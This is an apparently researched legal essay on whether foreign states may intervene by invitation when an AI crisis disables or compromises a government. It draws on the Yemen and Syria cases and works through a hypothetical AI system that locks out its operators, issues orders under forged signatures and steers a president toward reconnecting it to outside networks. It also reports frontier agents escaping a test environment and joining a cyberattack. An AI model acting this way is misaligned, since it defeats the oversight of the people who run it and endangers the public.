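# Intervention by invitation when an AI crisis disables or compromises a government

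## What makes an invitation lawful, and how an AI crisis could break it

Intervention by invitation means that one state sends troops or officials into another at the request of those entitled to speak for it. Governments do this often. In June 2014, Iraq wrote to the United Nations asking member states for weapons, military training and "advanced technology" to fight the armed group Islamic State, and an American-led coalition intervened that year. Peters, in *Principle and Practice of Armed Intervention and Consent*, discusses Iraq alongside operations in Mali, Syria, Yemen and The Gambia, where the intervening states also acted for someone who claimed to speak for the country.

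All of this assumes that someone is able to issue an invitation. Suppose a state has handed much of its administration to an AI system, and the system stops following instructions. The people entitled to request help may be unable to meet, they may disagree about who is in charge, or they may be relying on information from the system they want to remove. Neither published work on invitation nor published work on AI emergencies appears to address how the law of invitation applies in this situation, so any application is an inference from older cases.

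### The ban on force and the place of consent

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars member states, in their international relations, from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Customary law, meaning the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, also bans intervention in another state's internal affairs. *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent* (Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox, 2023) explains that "force" in the Charter covers only armed force, whereas intervention includes other interference in a state's political, economic and cultural life. In an AI crisis, foreign engineers who enter a ministry's servers uninvited use no armed force, but they may still breach the ban on intervention, so they need permission just as soldiers do.

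Consent is usually explained as making foreign force lawful because Article 2(4) protects states from one another, and a state that asks for foreign troops is cooperating with its helper. The state keeps its independence because it chose to ask. The British government took this view in 2014 when it joined the operations against Islamic State, saying that the prohibition does not apply where the territorial state requests or agrees to the force. On this account, the absence of consent is part of the definition of what the Charter forbids. Peters describes this as the mainstream view among scholars.

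Others treat consent as a justification that makes an act lawful when it would otherwise breach the ban on force. But the ban is a peremptory norm, a rule that two states cannot set aside by agreement between themselves, so an ordinary justification should not be able to override it. The legal scholar Butchard takes a position somewhere between the two camps, holding that consent means no "intervention" in the legal sense takes place, although one state still uses force on another's soil.

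The dispute affects which state has to prove its case on consent. A state that pleads a justification normally has to prove it. But if lack of consent is part of the definition of the ban, the complaining state arguably has to show that consent was missing. If the record of who asked for what is on the AI system that failed, the outcome could depend on who has the burden of proof.

Two other grounds can make foreign force lawful. Self-defence, under Article 51 of the UN Charter, requires an armed attack. The Security Council can also authorise force against a threat to the peace, if no permanent member vetoes it. Such authorisation is one of the collective measures that the Institut de Droit International's *Authorization of the Use of Force by the United Nations* (2011) links to the UN's main purpose.

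### The conditions of valid consent

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, set out the general rule in Article 20 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. An act is not wrongful towards a state that has validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. Most of the law on this rule concerns what makes consent valid.

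The most useful list of conditions for inviting troops is the Rhodes resolution, the Institut de Droit International's *Military assistance on request* (2011). The Institut is a learned society, so its resolutions are not binding. The resolution covers armed forces but not civilian engineers. It applies only below the level of civil war, in situations such as riots and terrorism, where the government is struggling against "non-State actors or individual persons", and a runaway AI system is neither. The conditions are still a sensible standard to borrow in an AI crisis, but a lawyer could object that nobody drafted them for one.

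The request must come from a competent inviting authority, a person or body whose statements legally count as the state's. The leading case concerns the contras, rebels whom the United States financed, trained and armed against the government of Nicaragua in the 1980s. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this support was unlawful intervention and that a request from the rebels could not have made it lawful. The judges reasoned that intervention is "already allowable at the request of the government of a State". If the opposition could also invite it, any state could intervene in any other at any moment, and little would remain of the ban on intervention.

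The judges did not need to explain in that famous passage how to identify a government, because nobody in the case disputed who governed Nicaragua. Lawyers have since relied on effective control (actual rule over most of the country) and recognition by other states, but these criteria can lead to different answers. When Germany evacuated its nationals from Afghanistan in 2021, it relied on the "continuous consent" of the government that the Taliban had just overthrown, as Peters recounts, and did not address whether the Taliban agreed.

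Who can validly consent also depends on the act. Only the head of an embassy can let the host state's police into the building, while a foreign military base needs agreement from a much more senior official. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, states argued over whether a regional authority could consent or only the central government could. By the same logic, the director of a national grid company might be able to admit a foreign engineer for a day, but not a battalion. It also matters whether the helping state knew, or should have known, that the person who signed had no authority.

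Consent must be free. The Rhodes resolution defines a request as the "free expression of will" of the requesting state, and error, fraud, corruption or coercion can each invalidate an apparent agreement. The Nuremberg Tribunal applied this principle to Germany's 1938 annexation of Austria, finding that Austria had not consented and that coercion would have invalidated any consent it had given. The Rhodes resolution also forbids an assisting state to use its help to subordinate the requesting state. A country with the only engineers able to restart a neighbour's power grid would have considerable leverage to do so.

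Clarity is the hardest condition to meet when a government stops communicating. The state must actually express its consent, and a helper cannot presume it on the ground that the state would surely have agreed if it could have been asked. Conduct can sometimes express consent. In the Savarkar arbitration of 1911, the tribunal found that France had implicitly consented to a British arrest on its territory because a French gendarme helped to carry it out. That case gives little support for inferring consent to a military deployment, however, because it involved one gendarme's help with one prisoner. The Rhodes resolution also requires a request for troops to be "specific" and requires notice to the UN Secretary-General, which leaves a record outside the country.

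A state may consent before an operation or while it is under way. If it approves only afterwards, it gives up its right to complain, but the entry was still unlawful when it happened. A treaty may not remove the need for a request at the time. During decolonisation, France concluded defence treaties with most of its former African colonies. According to the encyclopedia entry *Intervention by Invitation*, these let French troops intervene for "internal defence" at an African government's request. Article 4 of the Institut de Droit International's resolution likewise calls for a fresh request in the specific case, even where a treaty exists. A government that cannot communicate could not make that request.

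Article 20 also limits what an invitation covers. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's troops in the Congo, the World Court treated consent as limited in time, place and objectives, and Peters concludes that an operation becomes illegal once it oversteps those limits. Troops who stay after the agreement ends may be committing aggression. In an AI crisis, permission to enter a grid control room would not include permission to copy the tax records, or the AI model, from the servers next door. Even with the government's consent, the Rhodes resolution prohibits assistance whose object is to support a government against its own population, and assistance that conflicts with a binding Security Council resolution on the situation.

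Finally, under Article 5 of the same resolution, the inviting state can revoke its consent at any time, even if it gave that consent in a treaty. Revoking consent, like giving it, requires someone who can speak for the state, so if the government loses that ability after foreign forces arrive, nobody can tell them to leave. A fixed end date in the original request gives some protection, because the Rhodes resolution bars forces from staying beyond the agreed time without further agreement.

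Strictly humanitarian aid is exempt from most of these conditions. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court accepted that such aid is not unlawful intervention if it goes without discrimination to everyone in need. The judges had food, clothing and medicine in mind. Generators for hospitals would probably qualify, but engineers with administrator rights over a treasury would not. The Court was ruling on supplies, so it left open whether foreign personnel may enter to deliver them against the government's wishes.

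### Agreement on the rule, disputes over its use

Consent is less controversial than the other grounds for using force. It requires neither an armed attack nor a Security Council vote. In Resolution 387 (1976) on Angola, the Security Council recalled the "inherent and lawful right of every State" to request assistance from other states. States that rely on invitations and states that object to them both accept that a government may ask for help.

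States may disagree about whether an invitation came from a government. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the leader of Venezuela's National Assembly, declared himself interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro. The United States, Canada and many Latin American and European states recognised Guaidó, but the army stayed with Maduro, and the UN offered its good offices to both sides. In May, as Kritsiotis and colleagues relate, Guaidó's envoy in Washington wrote to the American military command for the region and welcomed its "strategic and operational planning". Under the Nicaragua rule, that letter carried considerable legal weight, but only if it came from the government rather than the opposition, and the answer depended largely on which state was judging. Premature recognition can itself expose a state to the charge of unlawful intervention.

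The rank of the official who issues an invitation can cause similar problems. *Intervention by Invitation* notes that the United States cited, among other reasons for its 1989 operation in Panama, an invitation from the head of government, who was not the president.

Resolutions by legal scholars have not closed these gaps. The Institut de Droit International took up the subject in 1900, 1975 and 2011. Its 1975 text adopted the abstention rule, under which outsiders may help neither side in a civil war, but governments have often acted otherwise. The International Law Association, another scholarly body, set up a committee in 2019. The ILA's *Use of Force Committee Interim Report* (2022) includes a paper by Eliav Lieblich, first published as "Why Can't We Agree on When Governments Can Consent to External Intervention?" Part of the reason is surely that the consent rule gives a large legal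 power to "the government" but lets each outside state, usually with an interest in the outcome, decide who that is.

### Loss of control, and where things stand in late 2026

The AI literature has no settled definition of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, defines it as when general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as having no clear path to regaining control, and includes cases where people passively cede control as well as those where AI systems undermine it.

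The Safety Report's definition covers both extremely costly recovery and impossible recovery, and the difference matters for the law of invitation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of emergencies on the same distinction. A foreign team can help restore control only if recovery is possible; otherwise, it can provide little beyond relief. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade events by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control, which is what a state that calls in its neighbours is dealing with, causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

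In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Some of its evidence was soon out of date. In July thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of further incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during a test, and OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months. That pause has ended, and in October the company announced that it would no longer let frontier models reach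 the internet during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

These systems escaped limits inside a company, and the company stopped them. As of early December 2026, no AI system is publicly known to have disabled a national government, and interference with a website falls far short of that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, likewise treats the evidence so far as evidence about component capabilities, not full loss of control.

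### The example state

Whether an AI failure could disable a government depends heavily on what the government has connected to the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can access, and what it is permitted to do. It also warns that reliance on a few models across many sectors creates single points of failure. The hypothetical country that follows has connected AI to its critical infrastructure, given it broad access and permissions, and relied on the same few models throughout.

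The example state is a republic of eight million people with a president, a prime minister and cabinet, and an elected parliament. It rents one general-purpose AI system from a foreign company and runs it in two data centres near the capital. The system drafts, routes and electronically signs the ministries' official correspondence. It approves public payments, including salaries and pensions, and settles transfers between banks. It also balances the power grid from minute to minute.

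On a Monday morning the system stops accepting commands from its operators but keeps running. It cancels the administrators' passwords and withholds payments. It cuts power to some districts but not others, in a pattern nobody can explain. Messages with valid government signatures continue to go out, and officials cannot tell which of them a minister approved. One, apparently from the interior ministry, orders the armed guards at the data centres to let no one in. By Thursday the hospitals are on generators and the shops take only cash.

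The country's own engineers cannot repair this. Some ministers want a neighbouring state to send forty specialists to isolate the system and run the grid by hand, with full access to the ministry and bank servers. They also want 150 soldiers to secure the data centres and main substations, and to shut the data centres down by force if the specialists fail. Both groups need consent because of the ban on intervention, and the soldiers also need it because of Article 2(4). Consent covers only what the state has agreed to, so a request for specialists alone would not allow the soldiers to enter.

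*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control through disruption even if no machine takes over. On this account, a group can fail because its members cannot come together to choose goals, because it freezes when it has to decide, or because the information it receives is distorted. A government's authority to consent to intervention can fail similarly, and in the example state this can happen in three ways.

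The government may be unable to act. Suppose the president is travelling and out of contact, the cabinet cannot assemble a quorum, and the constitution requires a parliamentary vote to admit foreign troops. Even if the neighbour is quite sure its help would be welcome, it has no consent, because the state has not expressed any. A deputy minister who can be reached might count as a competent authority if the constitution passes power down that far, but the neighbour would have to judge this from abroad, within hours, with no reliable way to contact anyone who could confirm it.

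The government may also be divided. The president might ask a neighbouring country for troops while the prime minister, with parliament's support, declares the request unconstitutional and asks a different country for help. Both may be acting in good faith, each believing that the other's messages are forgeries. The Nicaragua rule does not settle which of them has the authority to invite help, because both claim to be the government and neither is an opposition group in the ordinary sense. A country without electricity or wages does not have the months that Venezuela's rival presidents had to gather recognition from other states.

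The case of an influenced government is the hardest to detect. The president is in office, undisputed and within reach, and signs a specific request with an end date and a copy to the UN. But the damage estimates, the legal advice and the first draft all passed through the failing AI system. The request asks the foreign specialists to begin by restoring the data centres' outside network links, which an independent engineer would strongly advise against. It is therefore doubtful that the consent was free, but the law fits this case awkwardly because the familiar examples of fraud and coercion involve a state or a person who deceives or threatens, and an AI system is neither. A neighbour that checked only the signature would find nothing wrong, and would have little reason to hesitate because the request is prompt and clear, unlike the silence of a paralysed cabinet or the rival letters of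 a divided one.

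## Yemen: a president in exile and a divided council

In 2015 Yemen's president, who had lost the capital to rebels, asked foreign states for military help against them, and most governments accepted that he was entitled to ask. Ten years later, half the members of the council that had replaced him said its chairman had no right to order one of those states to leave. Both episodes raised the question of whether an outside state may treat one man's word as his country's.

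### A resignation, a letter and a flight

Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi became president of Yemen through a negotiated transition. Protests in 2011 pushed out the long-serving president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, and Hadi, his deputy, won the February 2012 election as the only candidate. A national dialogue followed, then a plan to make Yemen a federation of six regions. The Houthis, an armed religious and political movement from the far north, disliked the plan. In the summer of 2014 they exploited public anger over a cut in fuel subsidies and set up camps around the capital, Sanaa. They controlled the city by late September, with help from forces loyal to Saleh.

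*The Saudi-led Military Intervention in Yemen's Civil War* (Ferro and Ruys, 2018) recounts how the Houthis put Hadi and several ministers under house arrest early in 2015, and how the president and cabinet resigned together. The Houthis then issued a "constitutional declaration" that dissolved parliament and set up their own presidential council. In February Hadi escaped to the southern port of Aden and withdrew his resignation. On 24 March, as Houthi columns approached, he wrote to the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Gulf monarchies, asking for "immediate support in every form", including military intervention. He left Yemen by sea the next day, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), and news came on 26 March that he had reached Riyadh, the Saudi capital.

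The bombing began the same day. Saudi Arabia led the coalition, and every Gulf monarchy joined except Oman, which wanted to remain a mediator. Jordan, Egypt, Sudan, Morocco and Senegal also took part, while the United States and Britain gave technical and logistical support. In April the coalition announced that it had achieved its objectives and renamed the campaign, but the air raids continued much as before. A ground offensive in July recaptured Aden. Hadi returned to Yemen in September, but he reportedly lived mainly in Riyadh for years afterwards.

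Hadi signed the request on Yemeni soil, in a city his side still held, and left before the first strikes. The letter would have been much weaker if he had written it two days later from Riyadh. It was broad, naming the Houthis as the enemy and also asking for help against al-Qaeda and Islamic State. It gave no end date, and Saudi aircraft were bombing Houthi-held areas again in the autumn of 2026.

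On 14 April 2015 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2216, which reaffirmed its support for Hadi's legitimacy as president and noted his letter requesting help. The Council did not authorise the operation, and Ferro and Ruys reject any reading of the resolution as permission after the fact. But no Council member openly questioned the operation's legality in the debate.

### Whether Hadi could still speak for Yemen

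By late March 2015 Hadi's government had lost effective control of large parts of the country, although loyal units were still resisting in the south and east. Other states still recognized it. Yemen's ambassador to the UN still took instructions from Hadi and passed his letter to the Council.

The case for his authority is that recognition made up for the lost territory. Ferro and Ruys tentatively conclude that widespread recognition can compensate for a substantial loss of territory when a government asks for military support. They reason that international law has traditionally presumed in favour of the established government while a civil war is undecided, and that a government's lawful origin can partly offset its present weakness. The American lawyer Robert Chesney, writing within weeks of the first strikes, called the legal basis strong. His colleague Ashley Deeks thought the consent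 weaker than it would have been from a president still in power at home, but pointed out that states had intervened before for leaders who had lost control of their countries.

It was unclear whether Hadi still held the office, because he had resigned, and a president who resigns cannot ordinarily reinstate himself by changing his mind. The best argument that he remained president is that he resigned while a prisoner. If coercion invalidates a state's consent, it would be odd for a coerced resignation to be valid, particularly when the captors went on to dissolve the parliament. States that supported the operation simply kept calling him president.

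His flight raises a more awkward problem. *Intervention by Invitation* (2020), Mary Lobo and Stefan Talmon's study of how Germany defended the Saudi campaign, treats invitations from exiled presidents as questionable, and more so when the invited state is the one sheltering the president. That state can control whom he sees and what he hears from home. Germany did not dwell on these problems. On 27 March 2015, the day after the bombing began, its foreign ministry said it had "no doubt" that the intervention was legitimate under international law, because a legitimate head of state had requested it. According to Lobo and Talmon, Resolution 2216 then spared Germany and other states from having to answer the harder questions.

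Recognition is easy to check, which helps in an emergency, but it is also a political decision. Saudi Arabia recognised Hadi, sheltered him and bombed his enemies, so its recognition was weak evidence of his authority. The Security Council's view is better evidence because its members wanted different things in Yemen, but it came nearly three weeks after the first strikes. Ferro and Ruys also agree with those who warn that relying on recognition makes the law more subjective.

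### How other states reacted

Most governments approved of the operation or kept quiet. The Arab League welcomed it. The United States said the Gulf states were acting at Hadi's request to protect Yemen's legitimate government, and Britain, France and Canada also supported the operation politically. The UN Secretary-General, the European Union's foreign policy chief and China called for negotiations without saying whether the bombing was lawful. Iran said the operation violated the ban on the use of force, Russia said it had no legal foundation, and Iraq objected to bringing in outside forces.

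Support for the operation was less of an endorsement of Hadi's invitation than it looks. The Arab League based its support on the Arab joint defence treaty and the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Hadi's own letter cited both, and Saudi Arabia later invoked self-defence explicitly. A state that approved of the operation may therefore have accepted the invitation, accepted the self-defence claim, or accepted neither and preferred Hadi to the Houthis.

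### Self-defence, and help in a civil war

Ferro and Ruys reject the coalition's claim that it was helping Yemen to defend itself. Self-defence requires an armed attack with some external element, and before the coalition arrived Yemenis were fighting Yemenis. Iranian support for the Houthis could have supplied that element if it had been substantial enough. In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support does not amount to an armed attack. Some scholars would accept a lower threshold, a role in organising or planning the group's operations, but the evidence did not meet even that. The Saudi ambassador in Washington spoke only of reports that Iran was providing weapons, training and advisers, and the American State Department said it had seen no evidence of Iranian command over the Houthis.

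The coalition also hinted that it was defending Saudi Arabia. The Houthis had raided Saudi territory in 2009, and in 2015 they held heavy weapons and missiles near the border. Nobody claimed that they had attacked Saudi Arabia just before the operation, so the argument depended on the threat of a future attack. Even lawyers who accept self-defence against a future attack generally require the attack to be imminent, and the coalition offered no evidence that the Houthis were planning one.

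Ferro and Ruys disagree with the German government about the remaining justification, the invitation. They favour the abstention rule for civil wars, which bars other states from helping even the government. Its supporters commonly allow an exception, called counter-intervention, when another state has already helped the rebels. Iranian aid too small to count as an armed attack could still trigger this exception, but Ferro and Ruys argue that the response must be proportionate to the earlier interference. Months of air raids, an air and naval blockade and ground troops far exceeded anything Iran had done, even if every rumour about Iran was true. They conclude that the operation was a serious violation of the law on the use of force.

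The proportionality step is the least settled part of Ruys and Ferro's argument. They acknowledge that scholars have paid it little attention, and they defend it mainly as what the law ought to require. The step is irrelevant to anyone who thinks governments may always seek help against rebels. Still, their analysis recognizes that an operation may be unlawful even if the president had the authority to invite it, whereas Germany's statement treated the two issues as one. *Weathering the Storm* (2016), the earlier and longer version of their study, concludes that the Yemen case exposes the whole doctrine of invitation as indeterminate and prone to abuse.

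### Consent from a guest of the intervening state

The doubts about exile later became more specific. A legal analysis published by Just Security, an American law and policy site, discussed news reports that Saudi Arabia was holding Hadi in Riyadh under "de facto house arrest" because it saw his political activity in Aden as meddling. The Saudis had reportedly also stopped his sons, ministers and military officers from going home. In March 2018 a Yemeni minister of state, Salah al-Sayadi, called for Hadi's release and resigned a few days later.

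If the reports were right, the campaign had a serious legal problem. Under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (unrelated to Article 51 of the UN Charter), a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative. The letter of March 2015 predates the alleged detention, which would therefore not invalidate it. But Hadi would have lost the freedom to withdraw his consent, because he could not easily tell a host who controlled his movements to stop the campaign.

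Hadi's government could refuse other allies. In February 2017, after children were caught in the crossfire of an American ground raid against terrorist groups, it withdrew its consent to such raids but apparently not to air strikes. The Just Security analysis also notes that Hadi had addressed his letter to particular Gulf states, and that a state cannot pass on the consent it receives to another. On this view, his consent covered American help to the coalition only as long as it went through the states he had invited.

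### The council splits

By 2022 Saudi Arabia was looking for a way out of the war, and that April it pressed Hadi to hand his powers to an eight-member Presidential Leadership Council chaired by Rashad al-Alimi. *From coalition to confrontation* (Al-Dawsari, 2026) explains why the council was fragile from the start. Saudi Arabia backed Alimi, but the United Arab Emirates backed four of the eight members, whose forces made up most of the anti-Houthi camp. Three of those four belonged to the Southern Transitional Council, a movement that wants to restore the separate state of South Yemen that existed until 1990.

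In early December 2025 the southern movement's forces seized Hadramawt and al-Mahra, two eastern provinces on the Saudi and Omani borders. Saudi Arabia and the government told them to leave, and they refused. On the night of 29 December Saudi aircraft struck the port of Mukalla, targeting weapons and vehicles. The coalition said two ships had brought them from the Emirates for the separatists. The Emirates denied sending weapons and said the vehicles were for their own forces in Yemen.

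On 30 December, Alimi cancelled the joint defence agreement with the Emirates, ordered all Emirati forces out of Yemen within 24 hours, and told the Homeland Shield Forces, a Saudi-backed force he had created in 2023, to take over the military camps in both provinces. Long War Journal's *UAE forces to depart Yemen after Saudi demands, strikes* gives the text of his decree. Yemen's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the purpose was to protect citizens and maintain national sovereignty. But the government also closed its borders, ports and airports for 72 hours and let Saudi Arabia decide which traffic was exempt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Saudi Arabia bombs Yemen port city over weapons shipment from UAE* (2025).

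The three southern members and Tariq Saleh, a west coast commander whom the Emirates also supported, rejected the decree. They said the council must decide by consensus or by majority vote, and that a decision taken any other way lacks "constitutional and legal legitimacy". With four of the eight members opposed, Alimi could at best have tied the vote. Under the rule they described, his order was valid only if the chairman had a casting vote or a separate power over foreign forces, and the dissenters acknowledged neither.

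They went further and said that nobody inside or outside the council could expel a member of the coalition, because regional alliances and international agreements governed the matter. This claim is much harder to accept, because if no Yemeni authority could end the Emirati presence, the Emirates would no longer have been in Yemen by consent in any useful sense. It also contradicts the Rhodes resolution's rule on revoking consent.

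### Whether a breach of the council's rules binds outsiders

If the dissenters were right about procedure, the nearest rule for deciding whether the Emirates had to care is Article 46 of the Vienna Convention. Under that article, a state cannot escape a treaty by arguing that its representative broke domestic law on who may conclude treaties, unless the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and following normal practice.

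The International Court of Justice applied this test to a very similar dispute in its 2002 judgment on the border between Cameroon and Nigeria. Nigeria's head of state had signed a declaration on the maritime boundary in 1975. Nigeria later argued that the declaration was invalid because the Supreme Military Council, the collective body that then held executive power, had never approved it. The court agreed that rules on who may sign treaties are of fundamental importance, but held that Nigeria was still bound. It reasoned that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, and that other states have no general duty to follow one another's constitutional developments.

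By analogy, Alimi's order counted as Yemen's. Other states dealt with him as president, and a foreign government would not normally ask how his colleagues had voted. The best counter-argument is that the Emirates knew of the objection because half the council had announced it publicly. But the announcement showed only that the members disagreed about Alimi's powers. A breach is manifest only if the limit on his powers is itself clear and public, and the disputed procedure of a three-year-old council probably does not meet that standard.

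The analogy is imperfect, because Article 46 concerns entering into a treaty and Alimi was ending one. It also protects other states against a government that disowns a treaty it signed, whereas here the foreign state would have relied on Yemen's internal rules to stay. Article 67 of the Convention is closer to the facts, because it deals with notices that end a treaty and requires no further proof of authority when the head of state has signed. Whether a defence pact can lawfully end in 24 hours is a separate matter, and the troops' permission to remain could end sooner than the treaty did.

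An intervening state also has a practical reason to obey an order to leave, even when whoever gave it may lack the authority to do so. If half of a government wants foreign troops out and the other half wants them to stay, it is hard to say that the state still consents. For the same reason, a state should be slow to enter on a divided government's invitation. Obeying disputed orders to leave does let any faction with a plausible claim to office disrupt an operation that the country needs, but the opposite rule would let an intervening state stay as long as a single minister supported it.

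The Emirates rejected the Saudi accusations and then announced, also on 30 December, that it was ending the mission of its remaining counter-terrorism personnel "of its own volition". Al-Dawsari reports that by 3 January 2026 it said the last of them had left. Because it complied with the demand to leave without conceding that Alimi had the authority to make it, the episode is weak evidence of what states think the law requires. The Saudi-backed troops retook both provinces with little resistance, and three of the four dissenters soon welcomed Saudi-hosted talks on the future of the south. The Emirates kept considerable influence through local forces, which one expert estimates at nearly 200,000.

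### The war in autumn 2026

The government's hold on the country has since weakened again. In September 2026 the Houthis advanced down the Red Sea coast and captured the port of Mokha and an island in the Bab al-Mandeb strait, a defeat the government called "painful". The UN estimated that the fighting had displaced more than 80,000 people within two weeks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fighting in Yemen Intensifies as Govt Attacks Houthis Along Read Sea* (2026).

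On 4 October Alimi announced a campaign to retake all Houthi-held territory. Ravid (2026), in *Yemeni and Saudi forces launch counteroffensive against the Houthis*, reported that the Yemeni and Saudi governments had planned it for weeks, with tens of thousands of Yemeni troops on the ground and the Saudi air force providing cover and striking Houthi targets. The United States supplied intelligence and targeting support but declined Saudi requests to carry out strikes itself.

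The offensive failed. By early November the front was about 80 kilometres from Aden, and Alimi was replacing ministers and commanders, according to Xinhua's *Yemen's PLC chief reshuffles cabinet amid battlefield pressure* (2026). On 15 November government forces said they were pulling back from the strait to defend Aden. Ghobari's *Yemeni government force retreats from strait in major setback* (2026) described the retreat as the apparent end of the counteroffensive. At the end of the month the Houthis were besieging Taiz, and Alimi admitted the setbacks on television.

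Saudi Arabia's legal position is in some ways stronger than it was in 2015. The government it supports helped plan the October operation and announced it publicly, so consent no longer has to be inferred from an old letter. Saudi Arabia also has a stronger self-defence argument because the Houthis have been firing missiles at its territory, including at state oil company facilities. There had been no such attack in 2015. Whether an armed group acting without a state behind it can launch an "armed attack" in the Charter's sense remains disputed.

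The inviting authority, however, looks weaker. Hadi had won an election, though an uncontested one. The council holds its powers because Hadi transferred them under Saudi pressure, so it has less of the lawful origin that is supposed to offset lost territory. In *Yemen After the Saudi–Emirati Rift*, Shaif (2026) argues that the break with the Emirates damaged the government's legitimacy, and that excluding the southern movement from governing institutions threatens to fragment the country further. In August, Alimi said that the council had brought its divided forces under a single command, according to Arab News' *Yemen leader urges Houthis to disarm amid renewed military escalation* (2026). The government gave the same assurance in late November, after losing the coast.

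Yemeni politicians are discussing a smaller council, or a return to one president with two deputies. An analyst at the Sanaa Center for Strategic Studies told Al Jazeera that Saudi Arabia's position on any such change would be particularly important, in an article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post as *Military setbacks cloud future of Yemen's Presidential Leadership Council* (2026). Saudi Arabia, which relies on the invitation, would then have a large say in who issues the next one. If Aden falls, the government's claim to speak for Yemen will again rest almost entirely on recognition.

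### The example state's president abroad

Suppose the example state's president is visiting the neighbour's capital when the AI system stops obeying. He asks the neighbour for the forty specialists and the 150 soldiers, and half the cabinet at home publicly rejects the request. Yemen's case suggests that the neighbour may treat his word as the state's, since other governments still recognise him and a cabinet's internal rules rarely bind outsiders. Relying on his word is legally safer for sending the specialists than for sending the soldiers. If the published constitution requires a parliamentary vote before foreign troops enter, the neighbour can hardly claim that it could not have known, and it would be wise to hold the soldiers back until parliament votes. The president's location also weakens his request, because his host is the state that wants to send the troops. He would do better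 to make the request in person before UN officials or in a third country, particularly as nobody can trust his government's electronic signatures. He cannot expect the Security Council to settle the doubt in time, since it took nearly three weeks to back Hadi and the example state's hospitals were on generators within four days. If he later tells the soldiers to leave, the neighbour should withdraw them, even if the ministers who rejected his request now want them to stay.

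## Syria: effective control and the rule against joining civil wars

Syria's President Bashar al-Assad was in a different position from Yemen's President Hadi, who had wide recognition but little territory. When Russia began bombing in Syria on Assad's behalf on 30 September 2015, Assad still lived in his capital and commanded an army, but he had lost most of the country, and many governments had stopped treating him as the representative of his people. Whether he could invite Russia depends partly on effective control and partly on the abstention rule, which can bar outside help even when nobody doubts who the government is.

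### Tinoco and the test of effective control

The leading case on effective control arose from a coup in Costa Rica. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the minister of war, overthrew the elected president. He held an election, adopted a new constitution and governed until August 1919, when he left the country and his government collapsed. The restored authorities passed a law cancelling his contracts. Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company that had dealt with him, and the two states took the dispute to a single arbitrator, William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States.

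Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never led a real government, because he took power unconstitutionally and because Britain itself had refused to recognise him. Taft rejected both arguments in 1923. Tinoco had administered the country peaceably for two years, and no other government had claimed power. Taft reasoned that non-recognition is normally evidence that a regime lacks control, but that it loses much of its weight when other states withhold recognition because they disapprove of how the regime came to power. Britain gained little from winning this point, because the bank had known that its money was going to Tinoco and his brother as they prepared to leave. The oil concession was also void, because only one chamber of Tinoco's congress had approved its tax terms.

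Effective control therefore depends on whether most of the population obeys a group, whether the group runs the administration itself, and whether its rule looks likely to last. In 1950 the UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, proposed a similar test for choosing between the rival governments of China. The government should exercise effective authority, be "habitually obeyed by the bulk of the population", and be able to use the state's resources to meet its obligations as a UN member. The communist government already ruled the Chinese mainland when Lie wrote, but UN members did not give it China's seat until 1971.

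In practice, the presumption that favoured Hadi makes the effective control test easier to meet for any government already in office. Rebels have to show that they rule the country, whereas an established government usually keeps its status until its defeat is beyond doubt. This is partly because recognising rebels too early is dangerous, and partly because other states need someone to deal with during the fighting. A government that holds only a third of its territory can therefore remain the government even if rebels hold another third.

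The effective control test is inconclusive when nobody rules most of the country, and circular when a government's control depends on foreign troops. Assad had recovered most of Syria's large towns by 2018 with Russian and Iranian help, but that recovery cannot show that he was entitled to ask for the help in 2015.

### The abstention rule

The Institut de Droit International's 1975 Wiesbaden resolution defines a civil war as an armed conflict inside one state, either between the government and an insurgent movement or, where there is no government, between groups competing for control of the state. The definition excludes riots and local disorder. The resolution bars other states from sending troops, weapons, or even "instructors or technicians" to any party to a civil war.

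The rule against joining civil wars rests on self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own political system. The two main UN human rights covenants open with this right, and a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration adds that no state may interfere in civil strife in another state. On this view, the government is only one part of the state. If a large part of the population has taken up arms against it, a foreign army that rescues it decides a matter that belongs to the country's own people. A fair objection is that the outcome of a war is a poor measure of what the people want, since the better-armed side may win without foreign help and still have few supporters.

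Lawyers who reject the rule point out that the Nicaragua judgment mentions no exception for civil wars when it accepts intervention at a government's request. Olivier Corten, a Belgian scholar who broadly supports the Institut's approach, answers in *Intervention by Invitation* that the judges wrote "allowable" rather than "allowed", which leaves room for conditions. This wording is weak evidence, particularly as the court was dealing with help for rebels. Corten has a better argument from state practice. He finds that states never openly claim to be helping a government against its own population, and infers that they believe the law forbids it.

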